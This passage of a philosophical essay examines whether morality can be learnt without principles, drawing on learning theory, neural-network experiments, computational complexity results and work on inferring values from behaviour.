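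But resemblance to a prototype is also a pattern. If there are finitely many prototypes and a fixed way of measuring resemblance, we can state a rule that an act is wrong if it is closer to the wrongful prototypes than to the innocent ones. Dancy's argument works only if the measure of resemblance varies in a way that no rule captures, and the time people take to recognise a penguin is no evidence of that. Tsu's appeal to Horty has a similar weakness. Knowing that birds fly by default, and what overrides that default, may explain how people can use the word "bird" competently without relying on a feature that all birds share. But a finite stock of defaults is a set of defeasible principles, which is a middle position rather than particularism.

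Tsu also uses the philosopher Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern has to be short and clear enough for people to learn, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". This shows that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have more to explain. But failing to state a pattern is poor evidence that there is none, because people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks.

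McDowell's followers can reject the fourth premise. They hold that wrong acts are similar in how people respond to them, and that a learner has to acquire those responses to see the similarity. This helps explain why the foreigner has trouble with filial piety. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept that he has to live among people who use the term before he can apply it, and still maintain that the acts it describes have a pattern. Tsu replies that this is not enough, because they claim that the acts must have a pattern.

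The last step depends on what counts as a principle. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure. Tsu argues that people use the word consistently although the two have no unifying shape, and that being "either jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial a similarity to matter. Likewise, a list of every kind of wrong act would not codify morality in any sense worth defending. This is a fair point about lists, but it does not explain how people go beyond them. A person can learn a list of two minerals, but the second premise is that people recognise new cases, and nobody could use a list to recognise a kind of wrong that was not on it.

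Väyrynen doubts that the issue matters as much as both sides suppose. He found no direct argument for the shapelessness thesis in the literature, and he argues that if it is true of moral terms, something similar is true of many others. For example, the things that count as pain or belief may share no feature statable without psychological terms, and he sees no dramatic consequences from this for the philosophy of mind. If he is right, shapelessness cannot make moral learning harder than common-sense learning, because common sense also uses many terms like "pain" and "belief".

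The argument's second premise also does not establish what the normative task requires. Suppose everyone in a slave-owning society uses "wrong" in the same way and extends it smoothly to new cases. Their agreement is evidence of a pattern in their verdicts, which is what a descriptive learner needs, but it is evidence of a pattern in what is really wrong only if those verdicts are mostly correct.

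### Whether holism can follow rules

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept, for the sake of argument, that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another, but deny that this rules out principles. We could write a single rule to cover all three cases of the funny remark. Its being funny is a reason to make it if the listeners are receptive and it insults nobody, a reason against making it if laughter would keep people in danger, and otherwise no reason either way. McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant, who arguably thought that the happiness an act brings counts in its favour if it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise carries no weight.

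Dancy replies that if reasons are holistic, any principles that happened to fit them would be "cosmic accidents". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is just being a pleasure without malice, then pleasure is a reason only when malice is absent, and it is no accident that a principle fits this pattern.

Particularists can also say that principles do not *make* acts right or wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing an attacker in self-defence. Many people accept the verdict implied by a principle that forbids killing except in self-defence, but particularists hold that the features of the case determine that verdict, even though the principle matches it. This makes little difference to a learner. If a finite set of rules gave the right answer in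 every case, she could learn them, whatever explained their success.

McKeever and Ridge go further, arguing that reliable moral knowledge requires such rules. A wise person can judge a wide range of new cases, and they think this is possible only if a finite number of considerations work as reasons and a finite number of conditions enable or defeat those reasons in regular ways. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge exaggerate the range of cases anyone can judge well, since a person who is skilled in familiar circumstances may fail in completely new ones.

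### Reasons that combine in no statable way

A learner who knew every reason in a case would still have to reach a verdict from them. Particularists deny that people can always do this by adding up the strengths of the reasons for and against. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, takes them to deny that any finite formula yields the verdict in every case. He argues that they cannot combine this denial with holism and still say what a reason is.

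He considers several definitions of a reason for an act. It could be a fact that would settle the matter if it were the only relevant one. Holists cannot accept this, because each fact would then count the same way, for or against, in every case. It could also be a fact whose removal would make the act less right. Holists cannot accept this either, since removing one fact may change how all the others count. The remaining definition is that a reason for an act contributes to its being right.

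This idea makes sense if strengths add up. If a reason in favour has a strength of 3 and a reason against has a strength of −2, the total is 1, and strengthening the reason in favour always raises it. If strengths multiplied instead, the total would be −6, and increasing the 3 to 4 would lower it to −8, so the reason in favour would count against the act. Berker concludes that particularists need a guarantee that reasons in favour always raise the total and reasons against always lower it. He does not see how they could have one while also holding that no finite formula describes the total.

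Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers that a reason in favour of an act could be guaranteed to help even if no finite formula described how reasons combine. For example, reasons against an act might count double in some situations and once in others, with no finite rule identifying which. Lechler adds that particularists may not need a guarantee, because if reasons have counted in their own direction in every situation someone has considered, that person has some evidence that they generally do.

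Dancy denies that two reasons on the same side always make a stronger case together than either does alone. "Reasons are like rats", he writes, because two that are supposedly on the same side may turn and fight each other. In Lechler's example, someone is choosing between a bar with live music and a bar without. That the musicians are bad is a reason to avoid the first bar. That they play folk, which this person does not much like, is another. But if bad playing is easier to bear in folk music than in other kinds, the second fact weakens the first reason by more than it adds, and the bar looks better than it did when the person knew only that the musicians were bad. Lechler can explain this because the second fact is both a reason to avoid the bar and an attenuator, a fact that weakens another reason.

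Lechler's reply preserves the meaning of "reason" but makes the learner's task harder. If no finite rule identifies the situations in which reasons against count double, she cannot learn such a rule from examples and needs some other way to tell whether they count double in a new situation.

### Counting the possible moralities

Suppose each case has 10 yes-or-no features. There are then 1,024 distinct cases and 2¹⁰²⁴ (a 309-digit number) ways to classify them as wrong or not wrong. A learner who treats every classification as possible has to see every case to know all the verdicts, because any new case is wrong under exactly half of the classifications that fit the cases she has already seen.

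Now suppose she assumes that each feature has a fixed weight, positive or negative, and that an act is wrong when the weights of its features add up to more than some threshold. Learning theorists measure how much such an assumption leaves open by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases for which rules of the assumed form can produce every possible combination of verdicts. For weighted sums of 10 features, it is 11. Some choice of weights and threshold will produce any combination of verdicts on the eleven cases that have either none of the features or exactly one. For any set of twelve or more cases, the assumption excludes some combinations.

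The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. By one standard result, there is a method of prediction whose average chance of error on the next case, after *m* random examples, is at most

*d* / (*m* + 1)

where *d* is the VC dimension. With *d* at 11, 219 examples bring this down to 5 per cent. If all cases are equally likely, a learner who assumes nothing, and guesses whenever she meets a new case, has to have seen about 922 of the 1,024 to do as well. As with the earlier formulas, the result assumes that the examples carry correct verdicts and that some rule of the assumed form is right.

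A holist will object that features don't have fixed weights. On her view, the remark's being funny counts in favour of making it at dinner and against making it during a fire alarm. We can allow for this by giving some combinations of features their own weights. If "funny" has a weight of 2 in favour of speaking and "funny during a fire alarm" has a further weight of 5 against, the total effect of the remark's being funny changes from 2 in favour to 3 against when the alarm rings. The table gives the VC dimension when features can interact in this way in groups of limited size.

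| Interaction allowed | 10 features | 20 features | 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 21 | 41 |
| Pairs | 56 | 211 | 821 |
| Groups of up to three | 176 | 1,351 | 10,701 |
| Groups of any size | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

For 40 features and an average error of at most 5 per cent, the formula gives 819 examples if features do not interact, 16,419 if they interact in pairs, about 214,000 if they interact in threes, and over 20 trillion if they interact without limit. Limiting the size of conditions brought a similar reduction for decision lists. Finding suitable weights is also tractable when the size of interacting groups has a fixed limit and some set of weights fits all the examples.

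A learner can therefore manage even if every feature can change direction, as holism allows, provided that the direction of each depends on only a few others at a time. If people judge new cases well after one lifetime of examples, then either moral features interact in some such limited way or people start with assumptions that restrict the possibilities even more. This supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that there is a pattern, but it gives them less than they wanted, because a list of 10,701 weights is far shorter than a trillion verdicts but nobody would call it a principle. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini calls standards of restricted length and complexity "surveyable". A particularist can accept that morality has a pattern but deny that the pattern is surveyable.

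She can also deny that there are only 40 features, or any fixed number. Finitely many cases can always be classified in a finite table, so the strict claim that no finite set of principles explains every moral truth requires unlimited possible cases. Counting cannot refute that claim, but a learner who meets a feature for the first time has no past examples of what it does. The learner has to work out its importance from what she already understands, as the driver did when she opened the bonnet and found no engine.

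### A pattern that nobody states

A brain could store 10,701 weights, though nobody could teach them to a child as maxims. The philosopher Paul Churchland has argued since the 1980s that brains store knowledge in roughly this form, and he applies the idea to morality in *Rules*. He points out that an adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile for stealing an infant's food and give the food back, although chimpanzees have no language for expressing rules. He also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly among them after a stroke left her unable to understand or produce a sentence.

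Aunt Betty's case is good evidence that a person can exercise moral skill without putting rules into words. It is weaker evidence about learning, because she had learnt morality long before her stroke, with the help of language. Churchland's comparison with other skills partly makes up for this. A basketball player can tell a novice to pass to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring, but the novice still needs years of practice to learn to recognise that teammate.

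A neural network is a simplified model of how practice might do this. It consists of units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. In training, a program presents an example, compares the network's output with the correct answer, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Nobody gives the network a rule for classifying cases, and after training no single connection contains one.

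When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged Dancy to explain how people could learn right from wrong without principles, he suggested that neural networks might show how. By 2006 Guarini was testing this with small networks that classified cases of killing and of allowing someone to die. In his 2013 version, he described each case in a few phrases: who acted on whom (Jack or Jill), whether the act was killing or allowing to die, and one or more of six motives and eight consequences. The network had 8 input units, 24 units in a middle layer, and one output unit, trained to give 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. It received the phrases one at a time, and another 24 units stored the state of the middle layer so that earlier phrases could affect how it processed later ones.

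Guarini compared giving a network a verdict only after the full description during training with giving it one after each part. With the second method, the network could learn a verdict on "Jill kills Jack" before learning how the motive changed it. These partial verdicts always made training faster, and some networks could not learn without them. They work like defaults that later phrases can defeat.

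Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. To see what it had learnt, he treated the activity of the middle layer for each case as a point in 24-dimensional space. The permissible and impermissible cases separated clearly along the direction in which the points varied most. He had not specified which cases were alike, but training had arranged them by similarity anyway. For instance, he had trained the network to classify killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and allowing someone to die for the same purpose as permissible. By one measure of distance, the killing case was nevertheless closer to the permissible cases. He thinks this may help explain how an analogy can lead people to reconsider a verdict.

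Guarini found that he could describe his networks' behaviour with contributory standards, on which a feature such as killing always counts in the same direction but by an amount that varies with the rest of the case. Such standards allow for context without going as far as holism, so he did not think that the networks supported Dancy. The evidence is limited, though, because Guarini built the cases from a handful of phrases and supplied the verdicts himself. If his verdicts had treated killing as counting for an act in some cases and against it in others, the networks might have learnt that too.

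The networks show that it is possible to learn a pattern without anyone stating it, but they help Dancy less with the question of whether there is a pattern. A trained network of this design contains roughly 800 connection strengths. Anyone with those numbers and the arithmetic for combining them could write a finite description of exactly which cases the network classifies as wrong, though almost no one could understand it.

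Churchland also argues that even if a complete set of moral rules existed, people could not search it quickly enough to act. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not find the relevant one in time to make a pass. He makes the same point about chess. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a player who looks two moves ahead for each side faces 810,000 sequences, and one who looks four moves ahead faces almost a trillion. Brain cells are far too slow to check that many one by one. On his account, people recognise what a situation calls for without searching a list of rules, because millions of cells respond to it at once.

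## The view that moral judgement exceeds feasible computation

Churchland's figures for chess show that one method, checking every sequence of moves, takes too long. A cleverer method might be quick, unless the problem itself is intractable. Some philosophers have used results from complexity theory to argue that neither a person nor a machine could do everything morality requires. Others start from the relevance problem, the problem of finding which of the many things one knows are relevant to a case. Their argument does not depend on proofs about running time, so it could succeed even if the argument from complexity theory fails.

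### Choosing among thirty aid projects

Suppose a charity can support any of 30 aid projects and wants to do as much good as possible. If each project does the same amount of good whatever else the charity supports, and money is no object, it can consider them one at a time and accept each one that does more good than harm. But benefits often interact. A malaria clinic does less good in a village where everyone already sleeps under a net, and a water pump does no good unless another project delivers fuel. The charity then has to compare combinations, and there are

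2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823

of them, leaving out the option of supporting nothing. A committee that judged one combination a second would need 34 years.

If the benefits follow no pattern, the committee has to examine every combination, because any it has not examined could be the best. Even a simple pattern may not help. Suppose that projects interact only in pairs. The committee can then value any combination by adding up the numbers that apply to it from a list of 465, one for each project and one for each pair. But finding the best combination is still NP-hard. So a person could learn all the weights that moral features and their combinations carry, and correctly judge any act described to her, without being able to find the best act open to her.

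### What three moral theories require

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, analyses the problems an agent faces under three families of moral theory. He cites a few forerunners, including Reynolds's 2005 analysis of ethical actions. Stenseke concentrates on methods that always find the exact answer, partly because he thinks the theories require it.

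For consequentialism, Stenseke first imagines an agent with an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan. To choose one of *n* actions, she asks *n* questions. If she may combine any number of actions, she has to ask 2ⁿ − 1. If the order of her actions also matters, the number grows even faster. With four actions, she has to ask 64 questions instead of 15.

Real agents have no oracle and must predict what their actions will do. They can represent what they know as a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events affect the probability of which others. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators work at a railway station, which affects how stressed they are, which affects whether a trolley runs out of control. Calculating an exact probability and guaranteeing a close approximation are both NP-hard if the network can have any pattern of connections.

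The world also changes while the agent is looking elsewhere. Stenseke describes the manager of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. Whenever a babysitter attends to one child, the manager loses track of what another is doing. Finding the best way to allocate attention in such problems is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and most computer scientists believe that it extends well beyond NP. Finding the best policy is uncomputable when an agent sees only part of her situation and must plan for an unlimited future.

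Checking an act against a rule, as deontology requires, can be quick. Stenseke reports a 2020 study in which Lindner and colleagues found that deciding whether a plan is permissible takes linear time under two deontological principles but is PSPACE-complete under utilitarianism. The task is harder when an agent also has to interpret or justify her rules. If she follows the golden rule by asking whether she would want others to do the same to her, she needs at most *n* × *p* checks for *n* possible actions and *p* preferences. But a judge who followed this rule would never send anyone to prison, since he would not want to go there himself. Checking the preferences of everyone affected takes longer, but still only polynomial time if the agent knows what they all want.

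Choosing a moral rule gets much harder if everyone must have reason to follow it as long as the others do. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and finding the one with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. This applies to some justifications of moral rules, but many deontologists would say that a woman who keeps a promise because she made it has no equilibrium to calculate. Stenseke accepts that an agent who simply obeys a list of commands avoids this problem, but someone then has to supply a correct command for every situation.

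Virtue ethics concerns character. A full analysis would require a computational description of a human being, so Stenseke considers only the ability to learn from experience. He finds that a learner may need too many examples or too much computing time. Finding weights for the features of an act is tractable if some set of weights fits every example. But if mistaken verdicts in the examples mean that no set fits them all, finding the best fit is NP-hard. This case is more realistic, because moral teachers make mistakes. Stenseke adds that such results may have limited relevance in practice, because learning systems keep succeeding at tasks that seemed impossible a decade earlier.

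He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, though a machine that usually chooses well is consistent with everything he reports. His reasons also apply to people, unless brains can solve problems quickly that computers cannot. He develops this point in his Moral Tractability Thesis, which uses computational complexity to inform the philosophy and psychology of human morality. Its underlying idea is that if tractability limits human moral thinking, it also limits which problems we can reasonably expect a follower of a moral theory to solve.

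A utilitarian can accept this and keep her theory by treating the principle of utility as a standard for evaluating actions, not a guide for choosing them. The charity's best combination of projects is still the best even if no one can find it. But the intractability of the search is a reason not to tell the charity to find that combination, or to blame it for failing.

### The same problems outside morality

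Stenseke introduces his subject with a salad bar of 30 ingredients. Some taste good separately but horrible together, so finding the best salad takes a billion comparisons, the same number as for the aid projects. Other moral problems in his analysis also have everyday counterparts.

| Problem | Moral example | Everyday example | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best combination when effects interact | Aid projects | Salad ingredients | NP-hard |
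| Calculate a probability from many connected causes | Whether a trolley will hit someone | Whether it will rain tomorrow | NP-hard |
| Allocate attention when neglected things change unseen | Children in a kindergarten | Machines in a factory | PSPACE-hard |
| Fit weights to examples that contain mistakes | Verdicts on broken promises | Reports of which birds fly | NP-hard |

The proofs apply whether the values represent lives or flavours, so they cannot show that morality is harder than common sense, which already includes problems of the same difficulty. General planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, is PSPACE-complete even for everyday goals such as finishing errands.

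Whether moral judgement is computationally harder than common-sense inference depends on the moral theory. A consequentialist has to predict what her plans will do and compare the results, so her moral problem includes ordinary prediction and planning. But checking a finished plan for lies or broken promises may be much easier than making the plan. Someone who thinks morality consists mainly of prohibitions could therefore conclude that applying it is computationally easier than common-sense inference.

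### Settling for less than the best

Restricting a problem can greatly reduce the computation it requires. If the 30 projects are spread over six villages, five in each, and projects in different villages do not interact, the charity can find the best combination for each village separately. Each village has 32 possible combinations, including choosing no projects, so the charity has to check 192 in total instead of about a billion. Probabilities in a Bayesian network are also easy to calculate if each event depends only on the one before it. But these methods are reliable only when the restriction holds. If a clinic in one village treats patients from the next, considering each village separately is still fast but may give the wrong answer.

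Societies can also design their institutions to make moral problems easier. When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. Neither has to work out what the other wants, and each can guarantee herself a piece she thinks is at least as good as the other's. Stenseke suggests using complexity results to help design larger systems with similar advantages.

If no restriction makes the exact problem easy, the charity can look for an approximate answer. Suppose it can support only ten projects, that no project ever reduces the total benefit, and that each project adds no more benefit alongside others than it would without them. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten. Instead of comparing them all, the charity could pick the project that does the most good alone, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on, which takes 255 judgements. George Nemhauser,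 Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this method always achieves at least 63 per cent of the greatest possible benefit. The guarantee does not hold when projects depend on each other. If the pump and the fuel are each useless alone, the charity may never pick either.

If the best selection would save 1,000 lives, a 63 per cent guarantee covers only 632, and the other 368 people might object. The charity can reply that the method often does much better than its guarantee, and that people would also die while a committee spent years looking for the best selection. By her own standard, a consequentialist should stop searching when the delay would lead to more deaths than further search could be expected to prevent.

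Deciding how close to the best answer is close enough is harder. Stenseke mostly sets approximation aside because the acceptable distance may vary greatly from case to case. A guarantee about the total benefit also does not protect any particular person. The charity might achieve 63 per cent of the possible benefit every year while leaving out the same village each time.

For some duties, approximate compliance is not enough. A surgeon who obtains consent from 95 per cent of her patients has still wronged the rest. But she can find out whether a patient has consented without searching through a vast number of possibilities. Many such duties are easy to comply with exactly, but some are not. For example, a court must not convict an innocent person, and finding out who is innocent may be very difficult.

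High stakes do not distinguish morality from common sense either. A person crossing a road relies on a rough estimate of a car's speed, even though a mistake could kill her, and she allows a margin for error. When somebody else bears the risk, there is a further moral question of how large a margin she owes them.

Limited computing power can even improve behaviour. Two people might play 100 rounds of a game in which each does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Perfect reasoners who know the number of rounds will cheat in the last one, since nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves them nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Stenseke describes a 1985 result by Neyman that players with memories too small to count the rounds can sustain cooperation.

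### An argument from the halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), Massimo Passamonti argues that machines which learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. He bases this on Turing's result about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop. He calls moral reasoning "computationally intractable" for these machines, but his argument is about uncomputability.

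Passamonti imagines a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. The drone has decided to strike an airbase when civilians gather beside the base. It must now decide whether to abort, and if it is still calculating when it arrives, it will strike because that was its last decision. He then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would establish in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision. He argues that Turing's result rules this machine out, so nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide. He holds that without this guarantee the drone is not a moral agent.

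The inference does not hold. Turing showed that no single method can determine whether every program stops, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program always does. The drone's designers could give it a clock and an instruction to abort if it has not reached a decision within a tenth of a second. A neural network like Guarini's needs no clock, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each case. Passamonti says that his conclusion covers neural networks too, since nobody can read what they have learnt, but we can count a network's steps without understanding its connection strengths.

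A clock guarantees a decision, but not a good one. Still, the halting problem does not prevent good decisions if the program always stops in time. Passamonti also asserts that a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze, and no one can guarantee that a particular person will not. If moral agency required such a guarantee, humans would not be moral agents either.

### Learning from what people do

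Another result concerns learning. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. If their proof works, it may be possible to extend it to learning moral judgement from examples of what people do, although moral judgement is only part of human cognition and might be easier to learn than the whole.

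Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out other researchers' theorem and disputes what it shows. A learner receives examples, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. The learner has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that chooses an appropriate behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and it may fail to find one on some attempts. According to the theorem, even this task is intractable.

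The proof relies on another problem already known to be intractable. Someone receives a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers and a promise that either a short program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. She must find out which is true. If she had a quick learning method that worked on any data, she could apply it to the questions and test whether the resulting program did better than a coin toss. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

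Guerzhoy objects that a method could work on human behaviour without working on every kind of data. The proof covers data from sources such as cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is much more orderly; chess players, for example, make moves that the rules allow. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large research collection, which they have learnt to do. It would even apply to learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

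His objection succeeds because the theorem shows only that some sources of data are too hard to learn from, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them. Similarly, reconciling arbitrary commitments is NP-hard, but checking whether a person's appointments clash is easy, because they clash only if their hours overlap. A report in the Dutch journal Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk by van Rooij states the result more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The result therefore does not apply to a learner who begins with suitable assumptions.

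Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he considers how someone might repair the proof that it is intractable. One might argue, for example, that people can carry out algorithms themselves. A person with pen and paper can encrypt a message using a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the result from examples. But this would not show that anything we care about learning is equally unpredictable. Someone who argues that moral learning is intractable would have to show that people's moral verdicts are also this hard to predict from examples. That is implausible for much of everyday morality, since children learn to predict the verdicts of the adults around them.

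### Finding what matters

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue from a different difficulty. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as manipulating mental representations by rules that one could write as a computer program. Relevance has long been a problem for this approach, because almost anything a person believes may bear on what she should conclude or do.

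Suppose a woman has promised to drive her neighbour to the station at six. The neighbour is leaving a violent husband, who was going to a football match. The woman hears on the radio that the match has been called off. The husband will now be home early, so she ought to go at once. Nobody could have given her a rule that cancelled football matches matter to promises. The news is relevant only because of other things she knows.

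Checking every belief separately would not have been enough, since the news and the husband's plans are important only together. If she had a million beliefs and could check a thousand pairs a second, checking every pair would take almost 16 years. A computer could do it far faster, but it would still need a test for whether a pair was relevant, and no one has written down a general one.

Yet people often make such connections within seconds. Horgan and Timmons think the frame problem supports the views that people can master morality without a system of exceptionless general principles and that no such system fully captures morality. If any fact can matter given the right background, a list of principles and exceptions seems bound to leave something out.

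The weaker step is the one from how people judge to what morality is like. The exact rules of chess determine whether any position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play, and strong players approximate that answer without following every possible continuation. Morality might likewise have exact principles that people do not use when they judge. The frame problem therefore cannot establish Horgan and Timmons's view of morality, though they claim only that it favours their view.

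Moral judgement could still be computation even if people do not follow explicit rules. A neural network like Guarini's works without stated moral rules, yet an ordinary computer can run it. If the brain works in a similar way, the frame problem counts only against computation that follows explicit rules. Horgan and Timmons can agree, since they argue against the need for general moral principles, but then their argument does not show that moral judgement exceeds feasible computation. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably trained networks pick out what matters in a moral case.

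Another reply is that the argument's standard for competence may be too high. If competence required finding every relevant belief, nobody would be competent. The woman might easily have heard the news and thought of nothing but football. People usually notice enough of what matters in familiar situations, and that is what needs explaining. Someone who keeps in mind why her neighbour is leaving will be alert to anything about the husband, and can ignore most of what she hears. This does not explain how she knows what to keep in mind, but that is a much smaller problem than searching everything she believes.

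Common sense has the same difficulty in noticing connections between facts. The woman could also infer from the cancelled match that the roads will be clear, that the pub will be empty or that her brother will be free to help move a sofa. A moral theory can widen the search for relevant facts, as consequentialism does by counting effects on anyone at any time, or narrow it by making only a few kinds of fact matter.

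A person can miss a moral consideration in a way that better search would not fix. The child in the slave-owning society may see an enslaved man weeping for his daughter, whom his owner has sold. She doesn't need to search her memory to notice his grief, but she doesn't treat it as a reason against the sale, and she might still not do so with unlimited time to think.

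## What corrects a mistaken moral belief

A child who believes that penguins fly can find out that they don't by watching them at a zoo, even if every adult in town has told her that they do. No comparable observation would correct a child who believes that cruelty is fine. He can watch his friends mock a classmate's stammer, see her cry, and still think they did nothing wrong.

Three things might correct a boy who thinks it is fine to mock a classmate. Other people may tell him that he is wrong, but this does not help if they are wrong too. The consequences may surprise him, as when a joke he thought harmless leaves the classmate in tears, but they teach him little if he foresaw them and did not mind. Or his belief may conflict with another of his judgements, such as that his brother was wrong to mock him for his lisp. If he thinks mockery is fine even when he is the victim, this conflict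 does not arise.

### Correction by other people

For someone who only wants to learn a community's norms, other people's judgements can correct a mistake, as a penguin corrects the belief that all birds fly, but she still has to work out what people believe from what they say. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, imagine a woman called Karli who tells an AI assistant not to share her medical records. The assistant might infer that it should not tell her mother about her prescriptions, but Karli may not mind that and just not have said so. Later she marries and says that it may tell her husband what she is taking. Their system treats this as an exception to her earlier ban. Karli can always correct the assistant by saying more, because its task is to learn her wishes, but nobody has that sort of authority over whether cruelty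 is wrong.

Learners can also ignore the correction they get. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether agents built on language models could learn a group's norms from other agents' behaviour and sanctions. The agents learnt mostly at the start, then kept breaking norms without improving their beliefs much. One agent watched others make 173 moves that contradicted its belief about a norm, but revised the belief only after it broke the norm itself.

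### What behaviour reveals about values

People often infer others' values from their behaviour, and some computer programs try to do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot determine a person's values from her behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Her behaviour depends on both her values and the procedure she uses to turn them into choices, and the observer sees neither.

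Suppose a woman driving to lunch sees an injured cyclist and doesn't stop. If we assign a number to how much she values each option, at least three combinations of values and decision procedure predict that she will drive on.

| Value of driving on | Value of stopping | Decision procedure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the option with the highest value | Drives on |
| 0 | 0 | Drive on, whatever the values are | Drives on |
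| −1 | 0 | Choose the option with the lowest value | Drives on |

On the first explanation, she would rather get to lunch than help. On the second, she doesn't care either way and drives on out of habit. On the third, she would rather help but always does what she values least. A machine that accepted the first explanation when the third was true would try to serve her wishes but work against them.

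Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. If she stops for the next cyclist, we can extend the first explanation by giving that stop a value of 1, the second by adding the stop to her habits, and the third by giving it a value of −1.

The second and third explanations look absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, is not enough to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce all the woman's choices, and a few more lines then turn it into any of the three explanations in the table. A believable explanation would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify how much she cares about the cyclist and about her friend, and exactly how far haste or fear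 distorts her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it.

Even if someone found a short program for the believable explanation, a program almost as short could give the woman the opposite values and have her act against them. This assumes a programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code, as it does in ordinary languages. Someone could invent a language that expressed the believable explanation in a single symbol, but they would have to decide in advance which explanation to favour.

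Most people would never consider the second and third explanations, because they assume that others generally choose what they value most, except when they make certain kinds of mistake. Kleiman-Weiner's learner made a similar assumption when she inferred a woman's concern for her brother from the woman's choices. The assumption removes the ambiguity here, because if the woman chose what she valued most and was not indifferent, she valued driving on more than stopping.

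Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. The assumptions are partly factual, since they concern how minds work, but classifying a choice as a mistake also requires a view about what someone with those values ought to have chosen. If the woman drove on because the sight of blood made her panic, one observer might call this a lapse by someone who cares about strangers, and another might conclude that she cares more about her own comfort. The two observers could agree about everything she would ever do and still disagree about what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

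Knowing how a person reached a decision can help reveal what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. An observer who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner could tell which motive she had, but only by already knowing how to interpret her brain activity.

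People can still predict each other despite this ambiguity, since all three explanations in the table lead to the same predictions. The ambiguity matters when they want to help someone or learn from her values. In everyday life they usually manage to do both, because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. But an observer who correctly identified the woman's values would still not know whether they were good.

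### Railton's account of moral feedback

Railton thinks a moral learner can learn from how acts affect other people, as well as from what they choose and approve of. He begins with how animals learn their way around. A rat that has explored a maze forms a mental map of it that does not depend on where the rat is standing. At a fork, activity in this map runs ahead along each path before the rat chooses. If the rat does not find the food it expects, it can turn back and try the other path.

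Railton argues that children build a similar model of the people around them, including what each person wants and feels. The model is more useful if it does not represent everything from the child's point of view. For example, a child who benefits from an adult's favouritism still needs to recognise it, because the adult may favour somebody else next week.

The boy who mocks his classmate could learn from such a model as follows:

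1. He predicts that she will laugh along with everyone else.
2. He makes the joke, and she cries.
3. He imagines what the joke was like for her, which is unpleasant for him too.
4. He revises both his prediction and his opinion of the joke, so that the thought of mocking her again now puts him off.

Nobody has to tell him that he did something wrong. The third step depends on empathy, and Railton cites brain-imaging studies in which watching or imagining someone else receive a mild electric shock activates similar parts of the brain's emotional system to receiving one. He also distinguishes a person's own distress at another's pain from concern to relieve that pain. A boy who felt only distress might look away. According to Railton, infants of 9 or 10 months are already turning their attention from their own distress to the person who is suffering, and at 12 to 16 months they try to help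 without any reward. He suggests that psychopathy may be partly a learning disorder, in which people fail to learn from the harm they have caused.

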